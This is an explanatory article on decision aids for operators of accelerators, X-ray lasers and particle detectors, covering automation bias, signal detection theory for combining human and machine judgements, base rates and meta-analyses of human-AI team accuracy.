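# Decision support for operators of scientific instruments: automation bias, deference and the accuracy of shared decisions

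## What do operators of scientific instruments decide, and what help do machines give them?

Decision support for operators of scientific instruments is software that helps the people who run accelerators, telescopes, particle detectors and monitoring networks judge what their equipment is doing and decide what to do next. A *decision aid* may raise an alarm, offer a diagnosis, recommend an action or propose a whole procedure. The operator then accepts or disregards the advice, and either choice can be wrong. Psychologists and engineers have studied that choice for decades, mostly in cockpits, process plants and hospitals. They have studied it far less among operators of scientific instruments, so the vocabulary and most of the numbers come from other settings.

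### Three decisions in an instrument control room

At the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, a two-kilometre accelerator and a 200-metre magnet produce 120 X-ray pulses a second, which strike a sample inside one of several room-sized instruments. A visiting team usually gets the beam for three to five days and makes dozens of measurements in that time. In *A Multi-Scale Cognitive Interaction Model of Instrument Operations*, Segal, Hu and colleagues (2024) drew on several years of observation there to identify three roles that every team has to fill, whether with one person or ten.

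The *instrument operator* controls hundreds of settings from the screens, including motor positions, valves and shutters. The *real-time data analyst* watches the incoming data and estimates the signal-to-noise ratio. The *experiment manager* keeps the plan and changes it when something unforeseen happens, as it almost always does. A separate crew runs the accelerator from another control room about fifteen minutes' walk away, and the two crews communicate mostly by phone or shared screen.

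Operators repeatedly have to decide whether a reading, or a whole data set, is sound. At LCLS the analyst can judge this only roughly, because the final analysis usually cannot keep pace with the measurements. At the large particle detectors this is the job of *shifters*, crew members who watch the instrument or its data for a fixed shift. They look through sets of histograms for signs that part of the detector has failed. Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments*, describe two stages of this work. Online, shifters check new data every several minutes so that the crew can repair a fault before it spoils more. Offline, they inspect the recorded data again and discard what is bad, and accuracy matters more than speed. Each experiment needs hundreds of shifters a year. They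 are typically not experts, they apply different criteria, and none of them can look closely at every histogram at every step. *MEDIC* (2025), which presents a neural network for this task, notes that machine-learning models already assist the shifters as the volume of monitoring data outgrows what they can check.

The experiment manager decides whether to continue or stop a measurement. More data always helps, but by less and less. The standard error of an average is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the spread of the data divided by the square root of the number of data points, so halving the error takes four times the data. Measuring also uses up beam time and sample. A careful manager starts with dummy or control samples and saves the precious ones until the instrument works properly, but if the manager waits too long, the beam time runs out before they are measured.

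Finally, operators decide which setting to change next. Segal and colleagues call the most common form of this decision "peak chasing" and compare it to balancing a broom on one's hand, because the operator keeps adjusting controls to hold the signal at its best while conditions drift. Accelerator crews do the same on a larger scale, tuning the beam as its condition changes while staying within hard safety limits. Anzalone (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* that crews can often learn how good a setting is only by measuring it on the real machine.

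These decisions have timescales ranging from seconds for a motor to hours for the plan, and Segal and colleagues built a computer simulation to see how they interact. A stream of liquid carrying the sample wanders at random, and a simulated operator has to notice when the X-ray beam no longer meets it and then move the beam. When the simulated team had unlimited beam time, an operator who noticed smaller misalignments needed less data to reach the target error. When the beam time had a fixed end, a slower reaction made little difference, and re-planning mattered more. If the manager kept the original target error, the team ran out of time with essentially no data on its last two samples, which were the most important. If the manager could relax the target, the team collected some data on them. The result is plausible but rests on simulated people. Segal and colleagues describe the predictions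 as rough and have not yet validated the model against detailed measurements of real teams. They also did not simulate an operator who receives bad advice.

### From an alarm to a finished plan

Machines can help with each of these decisions, doing anywhere from a little of the work to nearly all of it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each function, the designer also decides how much say the person keeps. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, reproduces a widely used scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 6 it acts unless the human disapproves, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. If the operator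 is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

The most limited help a machine gives operators is an alarm. *Automated Anomaly Detection on European XFEL Klystrons* (2024) describes an alarm for klystrons, the tubes that supply radio-frequency power to an X-ray laser near Hamburg. Its developers trained a model only on normal waveforms, and the model flags any that differ from them. In two real cases, one of which ended in the catastrophic failure of a klystron on 1 February 2024, it flagged odd waveforms before the trouble grew into a breakdown. These results are encouraging, but two cases cannot show how often the model would flag a healthy klystron.

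A diagnosis also identifies the cause of a fault. The same laser accelerates electrons in superconducting cavities, which quench when they suddenly stop superconducting. According to *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022), the facility's quench detection system could not distinguish real quenches from "fake" ones and switched off the radio-frequency power in both cases. It did so without operator approval, and the operators then had to work out what had really happened. The paper's proposed method checks the measured waveforms against the relations implied by a physical model, and different faults produce different patterns of mismatch.

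Software can also recommend the next step and leave the operator to carry it out. Tuning software can work this way. Anzalone describes trained programs that map every state of a machine to an action. If a person makes the change instead of the program, the program's output is a recommendation.

With the most automated help, the machine writes a complete procedure and executes it, ideally after a person has approved it. The Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in California with more than 230,000 control-system variables, now has an *LLM agent*, a large language model that plans and carries out steps by calling software tools. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes how the agent turns a request in ordinary language into a full plan that a person can inspect, and then carries it out. The survey *Machine Learning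 Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) includes it among the agents of this kind that went from proof of concept to deployment in 2025 and 2026.

The more an aid does, the less the operator has to examine. An operator who receives only an alarm must still find out what is wrong, and may discover that nothing is. A finished plan removes the need to investigate, so the operator can catch its mistakes only by choosing to inspect it.

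### Hits, misses and the base rate

An alarm is either on or off, and either state can be right or wrong. As an invented example, suppose monitoring software checks 1,000 histograms, 10 of which show a real fault. It flags 90% of the faulty histograms and 5% of the fault-free ones.

| | Fault present (10) | No fault (990) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit: 9 | False alarm: about 50 |
| **No alarm** | Miss: 1 | Correct rejection: about 940 |

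The software is right about 95% of the histograms, but only nine of its roughly 59 alarms are true because the *base rate*, the share of cases in which the fault is present, is 1%. Jullian Parra and colleagues tested their own monitoring program on synthetic data with a fault probability of 30% per step. At that base rate, the software in the table would produce 270 hits and only 35 false alarms per thousand histograms. Shifters would find it a nuisance at the 1% rate but trust it at the 30% rate. The *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are true, therefore depends on how rare the fault is as well as on the software's *sensitivity*, its power to separate faults from noise.

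Published tests of instrument alarms seldom report all of the hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. *Anomaly Detection of Particle Orbit in Accelerator using LSTM Deep Learning Technology* (2024) reports that a detector at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, which watches part of the system that keeps an electron beam on its proper orbit, found between 68.6% and 89.3% of true faults. Few of its alarms were useful, because it also went off during a fault and while the machine was recovering from one. Whether those count as false alarms depends partly on the definition, since something was wrong but the crew presumably knew that already.

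### Words for following and refusing advice

The table describes the machine's errors. The operator's responses to those errors need separate terms, and researchers have not always distinguished between them. The mistakes in the instrument examples here are imagined, but most involve the real systems described above.

*Compliance* means following the machine's advice when it raises an alarm. Some synchrotron measurements run for days under a prepared plan, and *Machine learning enabling high-throughput and remote operations at large-scale user facilities* (2022) presents software that alerts the researcher to odd results during the run. A researcher who changes the plan in response is complying. *Reliance* means taking no action because the machine has raised no alarm, as when a crew leaves an unflagged klystron in service. Both are often sensible. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in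 *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, favour the two words because they describe only observable behaviour, not how much the operator trusts the machine. The distinction is also useful in practice because, in the studies they review, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

*Deference* is adopting the machine's judgement in place of one's own, whether or not that is justified. For example, a shifter defers when they would have passed a histogram but reject it because the software rejected it.

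*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to a *commission error*, which is acting on wrong machine advice, as when an operator relies only on the system, mistakes a fake quench for a real one and takes a healthy cavity out of service. It can also lead to an *omission error*, which is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The Jefferson Lab detector tends to miss less dramatic fluctuations, so an operator who waits for its alarm will miss those faults too.

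*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. A shifter is complacent if they stop opening the histograms that the software has passed, even though the software is known to miss faults. Someone who rarely checks a nearly perfect system may be dividing their attention reasonably, and a single missed fault does not prove them complacent. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both in experts as well as novices.

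The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. An experienced accelerator operator might see tuning software fail once, go back to tuning by hand and get a worse beam from then on. According to Drnec and colleagues, people commonly reject a machine's advice when they expected a great deal of the machine and then saw it err, or when they have more confidence in their own skill than in the machine's. In either case, rejecting the advice is correct if the operator really is better than the software.

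In an older and broader scheme, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called it *use* when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off, *misuse* when they rely on it too much, and *disuse* when they neglect it. Automation bias and complacency are forms of misuse, and algorithm aversion is a form of disuse. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because nobody considered the base rate when setting the balance between false alarms and misses. The fifty false alarms in the table are a small example, and a crew that mutes the software because of them is reacting to a poor setting more than showing prejudice. Their fourth term, *abuse*, is when designers and managers automate a task without regard to how this affects the people left in charge.

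### Why findings from cockpits carry over only in part

Pilots and power-plant operators repeat much the same work and can rehearse failures in a simulator. Segal and colleagues argue that neither is true at a facility like LCLS. Nearly every experiment is at least somewhat new. The staff scientists know their instrument thoroughly but not each new experiment on it, and the visiting team may include students who have never seen the place. A "flight simulator" is not feasible given the complexity and cost, and a perfect simulator of the science itself cannot exist, because if it did, nobody would need the instrument. Beam time is also too scarce for ordinary experiments on the operators, which is a large part of why so few exist.

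This affects how an operator comes to trust an aid. In a typical laboratory study, the machine has a fixed error rate that participants can learn over many trials. On an instrument, the error rate may change. When Jullian Parra and colleagues changed the simulated operating conditions halfway through one of their tests, their program's accuracy dropped. Real beams and detectors change in the same way, so a crew's trust may be based on how the machine performed last month, even though it no longer performs that way.

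It can be hard to find out whether the operator or the machine was right. A pilot who ignores a true warning will usually find out soon, but an experiment manager who stops a measurement too early may find out weeks later from the full analysis, or never, if no one measures that sample again. The problem is worse for signals that nobody expected, because no one can list in advance what the software should find. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence for Science in Japan 2024 Community Report* (2026) calls anomaly detection "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. Even where labels exist, they are often the judgments of earlier shifters. An aid that learns from those judgments also learns some of their mistakes, and testing the aid against them measures its agreement with people more than its accuracy.

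Some instrument jobs resemble a pilot's more closely than others. Klystrons repeat the same operation with every pulse, and a catastrophic failure is obvious. The crew that monitors them works much like a power-station crew, so findings about alarms and attention should apply there reasonably well. Those findings are a weaker guide for an experiment manager with four hours of beam time left who has to judge whether an unfamiliar sample has yielded enough data.

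## When should an operator follow the machine?

An operator who disagrees with the machine has to decide whose judgement should count for more. Two imperfect observers with different evidence can together be more accurate than either alone, so deferring to the better one is not always best. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1940s to describe decisions about signals in noise, gives the exact conditions under which this happens. The theory describes an ideal operator, and real operators do worse. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) note in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* that people with an aid typically perform between the level of the person alone and that of the machine alone. The ideal is still needed to judge whether an operator followed the machine too much or too little.

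### Two observers and one decision

Suppose an operator has to judge, for each period of operation, whether an instrument has a fault. The theory represents the operator's impression as a number that tends to be higher when there is a fault. Noise makes the number vary, and in the simplest version of the theory it follows a bell curve of the same width with or without a fault. The operator's sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the value above which the operator answers "fault", and a neutral criterion lies midway between the centres. If half of all cases contain a fault and the criterion is neutral, the share of correct answers is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

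Take an operator with $d'_h = 1.5$ and a machine with $d'_a = 2.0$, both invented values. Alone, the operator is right 77% of the time and the machine 84%. If the machine displays its full reading, the operator can multiply each reading by a weight and add the two. When the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to the sensitivities. The centres of the combined curves then lie $d'^2_h + d'^2_a$ apart, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d'^2_h + d'^2_a}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the combined sensitivity:

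$$d'_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{d'^2_h + d'^2_a} = \sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.0^2} = 2.5$$

That is 89% correct. The weaker observer has raised the stronger one's accuracy by five percentage points.

The weights don't have to be exact. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, also give a formula for an operator who weights both readings equally, $(d'_h + d'_a)/\sqrt{2}$. Here it yields 2.47, so equal weighting loses almost nothing. It does harm when the two observers differ greatly in sensitivity. If an operator with a sensitivity of only 0.5 gave both readings equal weight, accuracy would fall from the machine's 84% to 81%, whereas weighting the operator's reading properly would raise accuracy slightly.

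### When both make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that the operator and the machine err independently. Independence means that, for a given true state of the instrument, knowing the operator's error doesn't help predict the machine's. If a shifter and a neural network look at the same histogram, a statistical fluctuation in it can mislead both. In the extreme case, the two sources are identical and the second adds no information. *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995) illustrates this with two aircraft engine gauges that display the same information.

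Between the extremes, the gain depends on the correlation $r$ between the two sets of errors. Hays takes a general formula from a 1994 analysis by Robert Sorkin and Huanping Dai, who modelled each group member's noise as partly private and partly shared. For two observers it reduces to

$$d'_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{\frac{d'^2_h + d'^2_a - 2r\,d'_h d'_a}{1 - r^2}}$$

If the operator's and the machine's errors have a correlation of $r = 0.5$, the combined sensitivity in the example falls from 2.5 to about 2.08, or 85% correct, and most of the gain over the machine alone disappears. The best weight for the operator's reading also falls, from three quarters of the machine's weight when the errors are independent to two fifths at $r = 0.5$. At $r = 0.75$, which is the ratio of the operator's sensitivity to the machine's, it falls to zero, and the ideal operator adopts the machine's answer.

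A less sensitive colleague can therefore be the better partner. Hays cites Robin Hogarth's suggestion that a group may gain from a member who lowers the correlation, even if that member isn't the best observer. Paired with the example machine, an operator with a sensitivity of 1.0 and independent errors would reach a joint sensitivity of 2.24, more than the operator with a sensitivity of 1.5 reaches at $r = 0.5$. In a control room, someone who checks a different sensor or phones the accelerator crew could be a better partner than an expert who studies the same plot the software uses.

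### What a yes or no leaves out

Most alarms don't pass on the machine's full reading. An alarm that barely crossed its threshold looks the same on the screen as one with overwhelming evidence behind it, so the operator cannot give the second more weight. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best that an operator could do with such an alarm and fitted an approximation to the results:

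$$d'_{\text{both}} \approx \sqrt{d'^2_h + d'^2_a - 0.3\,d'_h d'_a}$$

For the example, this gives 2.31 if the designer chose the alarm threshold to suit the pair. With a neutral threshold, the exact formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a later experiment, give 2.27, or 87% correct. Reducing the machine's reading to a yes or no therefore loses about two fifths of what the operator could have added.

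Combining person and machine helps most when the two are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar find that an operator with a sensitivity of 1.0 reaches about 1.3 with an equally sensitive alarm, but only 1.08 with an alarm half as sensitive. If the alarm has a sensitivity of 2.0, the pair reaches 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. They think these figures are probably too high for practice, because the operator and the alarm will often have correlated information.

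The analysis leaves out the operator's effort. An alarm that adds little accuracy may still be worth having if consulting it takes less work than watching the raw signals all night.

### One fault in two hundred periods

The examples so far have assumed that half of all cases contain a fault. Real faults are much rarer, so most alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of the histograms. Suppose one monitoring period in 200 contains a fault, and the machine detects 95% of faults but also raises an alarm in 5% of healthy periods. In 20,000 periods, it detects 95 of the 100 faults and raises 995 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms are true, even though its sensitivity is 3.3, far above the 2.0 of the machine discussed so far.

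The calculation is easier in odds. Before the machine gives any output, the odds of a fault are 1 to 199. An alarm is 19 times as likely in a faulty period as in a healthy one (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 19:

$$\frac{1}{199} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = \frac{19}{199} \approx \frac{1}{10.5}$$

Silence is 19 times as likely in a healthy period as in a faulty one, so it divides the odds of a fault by 19, leaving them at 1 to 3,781. It is therefore very strong evidence that the instrument is healthy. An alarm makes a fault much more likely, but still improbable.

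At odds like these, the sensible response to an alarm is often to look for more evidence before doing anything drastic. If a second check with the same error rates and independent errors also indicates a fault, the odds of a fault rise to 361 to 199, a probability of 64%. If the second check only reads the same faulty sensor through another program, the probability stays at 9%.

### Two criteria and the price of a mistake

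An ideal operator should therefore demand less evidence after an alarm than after silence. This is the core of Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 *contingent criterion model*, in which the operator judges the remaining evidence by a lenient criterion after an alarm and a strict one after silence. In the same year, Sorkin and Woods analysed a human monitor and an alarm as a single detection system, whose sensitivity depends on the thresholds of both.

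The criterion can be expressed as a ratio, $\beta$: how many times likelier the operator's own evidence must be under a fault than under no fault before the operator should act. Write $p$ for the base rate, $H$ for the machine's hit rate and $F$ for its false-alarm rate. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of acting on a healthy instrument, each compared with the correct response. In the form that Meyer and Kuchar give, the two ideal criteria are

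$$\beta_{\text{alarm}} = \frac{C_F}{C_M}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{F}{H} \qquad \beta_{\text{silence}} = \frac{C_F}{C_M}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{1-F}{1-H}$$

If the two mistakes are equally serious, the operator's thresholds are the odds from the last calculation, inverted. After an alarm, the operator should act only if their own evidence favours a fault by more than 10.5 to 1, and after silence only if it does so by more than 3,781 to 1. Without the machine, the threshold would be 199 to 1. An operator with a sensitivity of 1.5 who applied the first threshold would dismiss nearly four out of five true alarms. For most instruments that would be absurd, because the two mistakes are rarely equally serious.

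If a missed fault destroys a component and costs a hundred times as much as a needless interruption, both criteria fall by a factor of 100. After an alarm, the operator should now intervene unless their own evidence favours a healthy instrument by more than about 9.5 to 1. After silence, they should intervene only if it favours a fault by at least 38 to 1. The crew will be right to accept the many needless interruptions that result.

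Changes in costs or base rates multiply both criteria by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. In this example, the silence criterion is always 361 times the alarm criterion. How differently an operator treats alarms and silences should therefore depend only on how good the machine is.

Bartlett and McCarley report that people shift their criterion in the right direction after an alarm or silence, but by less than the ideal amount. They warn that this does not prove people follow the model, because any tendency to agree with the machine would produce a similar shift. An experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto, described by Meyer and Kuchar, suggested that people's sensitivity may also change when an alarm sounds, perhaps because they examine the evidence more carefully.

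### When deference is correct

In the simplest case, the operator has no evidence beyond the machine's output. The best choice then depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless intervention, and following the machine is best across a very wide range. In the example with one fault in 200 periods, the operator should follow the machine, both when it raises an alarm and when it is silent, if a miss is between 10.5 and 3,781 times as bad as a needless intervention. The operator should ignore the alarm below that range and intervene every time above it.

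An operator may also look at a great deal of data without adding any information. If the software has already used every waveform on the screen, and used it better, the operator's reading may deserve no weight, as in the earlier example at a correlation of 0.75. But if the operator knows something that was never entered into the software, such as that a colleague has just opened a valve or that the sample has run out, that one fact can completely outweigh an alarm.

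The decision is harder when the operator has useful evidence but cannot weigh it well. The table again assumes an operator with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a machine with a sensitivity of 2.0, with equal base rates and neutral criteria. It includes two crude ways of settling disagreements that Bartlett and McCarley examine as models of what people might do.

| How the pair decides | Correct |
|---|---|
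| Operator alone | 77% |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 81% |
| On disagreement, follow the machine 84% of the time, at random | 83% |
| Always follow the machine | 84% |
| Combine full readings ideally, errors correlated at 0.5 | 85% |
| Combine the machine's yes or no ideally with independent evidence | 87% |
| Combine full readings ideally, independent errors | 89% |

Both crude methods do worse than always following the machine. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, recommend that operators rely on the system if its sensitivity exceeds their own and otherwise do the task by hand. This rule loses whatever the weaker of the two could have added, but the operator only has to know which is better.

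Trusting the machine too much does less harm than trusting it too little when the machine is the better observer, and more harm when the operator is. Meyer and Kuchar model these errors by letting the operator's criterion shift further than the ideal, or less far. In the table's yes-or-no case, an operator who shifts half as far as they should, or twice as far, still gets 85% right. One who shifts only a quarter as far gets 82%, less than the 84% they would get by deferring to the machine. Too much trust can't bring accuracy below that 84%, because the operator overrules the machine only on very strong evidence, but too little can bring it down to the 77% the operator would get alone.

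People do not seem to adjust as the theory recommends. In an experiment with 127 participants, *Leaving money on the table* found that people fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which deference would have helped them most.

All of this assumes that the operator knows the machine's current accuracy, which can change with the beam. If the example machine's sensitivity fell from 2.0 to 0.5 and nobody noticed, an operator who kept deferring to it would be right 60% of the time, compared with 77% if they had decided alone.

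### The duty to judge

Some philosophers object to deference for reasons that have little to do with error rates. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they liken to negligence, the operator follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the operator knows of such evidence and follows the machine anyway. They call this *epistemic deference*, in which the operator treats the machine as a higher authority on what is true. They argue that it interferes with the operator's autonomous agency and compromises a duty to exercise human judgement where the stakes are high.

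Good judgement sometimes requires following the machine against one's own impression. In the yes-or-no case from the table, the operator's unaided answer would differ from the machine's in 31% of cases. The ideal operator gives way in 23% of all cases and overrules the machine in 8%. Giving way is right 71% of the time. An operator who refused on principle to act against their own reading would make more mistakes, and other people would suffer the consequences, such as the visiting team whose last sample is in the beam.

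Jovchevski and colleagues could accept much of this. They describe strong automation bias as an "excessive and unwarranted transfer of trust", and an operator who defers to a machine with a well-measured record isn't obviously doing that. The disagreement is then about whether the trust is warranted, which a crew can partly settle by measuring the machine's accuracy. An operator who checks the machine's record, defers on routine cases and checks again when conditions change still exercises judgement, though more about the machine than about each histogram. The objection is much stronger against an operator who has never seen the machine's error rates, or whose employer expects agreement regardless. Accuracy also does not fully answer the point about autonomy, since a person can reasonably value making their own decisions even if it means more errors.

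Deference also affects who is responsible when things go wrong. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, measure the operator's causal responsibility for a series of decisions as the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everything on the machine's side is known. An operator who always follows the machine scores zero, because the outcomes would have been the same without the operator. Even the ideal operator in the yes-or-no case, who overrules the machine about one time in twelve, scores no more than about 0.41. A facility that wants accurate decisions from a superior machine therefore cannot also hold the operator fully responsible for them, at least in this causal sense.

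For a single event, Douer and Meyer propose a separate measure of how reasonable the operator's action was, given what the operator knew at the time. Their example is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over \$2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own systems. Whether ignoring the warning was unreasonable depends on how many similar warnings had been false and how much it would have cost to investigate this one. Similarly, if an operator dismisses an alarm that had a 9% chance of being true and then loses a klystron, the loss alone does not show that the decision was bad.

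## How accurate are people and machines together in experiments?

An ideal operator with a decision aid never does worse than the better of the two would alone. To find out how close real people come, an experimenter has to measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *Augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than either one alone. Suppose a shifter judges 70% of histograms correctly, the software 90%, and the shifter with the software 85%. There is augmentation, because the shifter does better with the software, but no synergy, because the software does better alone. An experimenter who never tested the software alone would see the shifter improve from 70% to 85% without learning that the software could have reached 90% by itself.

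### Averages over hundreds of experiments

The largest collection of results dates from October 2026. In it, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with the AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). Only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, also included the AI alone. In those, the pair did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.35$, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

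Hedges' $g$ puts results measured in different units on one scale. Researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups, then shrink the result slightly because small samples exaggerate it. If scores follow a bell curve, $g = 0.53$ means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, and $g = -0.35$ means that the average pair falls at about the 36th percentile of the stronger partner's scores. These figures combine measures of speed, accuracy and quality, so nobody can convert them into a number of missed faults.

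AI agents did nearly all the work of this meta-analysis. They collected 15,495 records by following citations to and from an initial set of papers, then kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts and 420 after reading the full papers. They then extracted the averages, spreads and sample sizes. The process repeats as new studies appear, so the published estimate will change.

A model from a different developer checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final inclusion decisions, and it found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers does not rule out errors in almost one paper in ten. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but they regard this only as a sanity check. They acknowledge that different models may make the same mistakes.

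Results vary widely between experiments, and sampling error explains less than a tenth of that variation for both augmentation and synergy, so the averages are a poor prediction for any particular control room. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits over the person alone, which suggests that the average of 0.53 may be too high. The negative synergy result looks more reliable, because removing eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero.

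The restriction to generative AI matters more for instruments because it excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, including most of the alarms and fault detectors that accelerator crews use. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is closer to those tools. It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person, the machine and the pair. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy −0.23. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution that these experiments mostly predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers, so the figures may not describe work with current systems. A crew whose alarm is a simple classifier therefore has reason to prefer the older figures.

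The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, and their results are in the same direction. This is fairly strong evidence that a person and a machine together usually perform worse than the better of the two alone. However, the meta-analyses are not fully independent, because they share a research team and a statistical method.

### Who was better to begin with

In the 2024 data, synergy averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. The average for creation tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two averages is statistically significant. Judging whether a histogram is good is a decision task, while drafting a measurement plan is closer to a creation task.

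The gap was wider when Vaccaro and colleagues sorted the results by whether the person or the machine did better alone. When the person did, the pair outperformed both, with synergy of 0.46, but synergy was −0.54 when the machine did. They illustrate this with two tasks from one study. The AI alone was 73% accurate on both. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On images of birds, people went from 81% alone to 90% with the AI, well above what either achieved alone.

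Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but much of the same pattern could arise if people always relied too heavily on their own judgement. With even a little attention to the machine, they would score higher than either could alone when they are the better judge, but somewhere between the two individual scores when the machine is better.

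The hotel-review task also left people almost no room to improve on the AI, which was 73% accurate on its own. If half the reviews were fake and the AI's errors were independent of the person's, someone who combined both judgements ideally would have reached only about 73.4%. The participants scored four points below the AI.

The 2026 data partly fit this pattern. The AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work or when the AI's output came with an explanation, though neither had a significant effect in 2024. All of these 2026 comparisons are exploratory. The features overlap across studies, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

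### Coloured dots

Averages cannot show how people use a machine's advice. Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants from an Australian university. The experiments come close to the textbook case of two observers making one decision. Participants imagined that they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral. Each picture was a field of random blue and orange dots, split 52% to 48%, and participants had to name the majority colour. They judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with an aid that gave its answer first. The instructions stated that the aid was right 93% of the time, and participants learned after every picture whether they had been right.

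The experimenters generated the aid's readings separately from the dots in each picture, so its errors were independent of the participants' errors. Participants could therefore get the full benefit of combining two observers, and an ideal participant would have been right about 96% of the time.

Actual participants' accuracy rose from about 84% alone to about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by always following the aid. The aid raised their sensitivity ($d'$) by 0.54. Their aided sensitivity was still 1.00 below the ideal and 0.29 below that of someone who always defers to the better observer, but it was 0.27 above that of someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement. The closest match was a rule of following the aid at random in 93% of disagreements, which predicts a sensitivity 0.11 higher than theirs.

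They were probably not using that rule, however, because it predicts a much stronger tendency to agree with the aid than they showed. Their criterion shifted only about half as far after each verdict as the rule requires. Bartlett and McCarley could explain this equally well in two ways. Either everyone shifts their criterion too little, or each person gives way in a fixed share of disagreements, and that share varies from almost never to almost always. They favour the first explanation because it seems unlikely that people would have no common tendency. In a control room, the first explanation would mean that an operator overrules the machine mostly when their own evidence is strong, while the second would mean that they are just as likely to do so when it is weak.

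In the first and third experiments, the aid displayed a number for how strong its evidence was. The number made no measurable difference. The aid improved sensitivity by 0.48 with the number, by 0.55 without it, and by 0.58 in the third experiment, which had the number and also awarded points for correct answers. These differences are well within chance. Even a crude rule could have helped participants, such as accepting the aid's verdict when the number was high and relying on their own judgment when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have ignored the number to save effort.

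### Faces and ships

Face matching is closer to a real job, since border officers compare travellers with their passport photographs every day. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which people compared two photographs after seeing the verdict of a simulated recognition system. The verdicts came from a real neural network, with a few errors added. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) report in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* that participants improved when the system was more than 90.5% accurate, but never matched its accuracy, because they overturned correct decisions and accepted wrong ones. For example, the accuracy of 101 participants rose from 76% to 85% with a system that was right on 82 of 84 pairs.

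In the new experiment, 160 online participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system they knew was 95% accurate. Half of the pairs showed the same person. Participants made about seven errors in 40 pairs alone and about three and a half with the system, while the system itself made two. If the errors were independent, an ideal participant using the system would have reached just under 96% accuracy, less than one percentage point above the system alone. The average participant using it scored nearly four points below the system alone.

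Most participants seem to have known that the system was better. On average, they estimated its accuracy at 88% and their own at 64%, well below the 82% they actually scored. Only 25 of the 160 thought they were better than the system, and only 12 expected to score above 95% with its help. The median improvement was 10 points among those who said they trusted the system and 6.25 among the 30 who said they did not, but both groups were still less accurate than the system.

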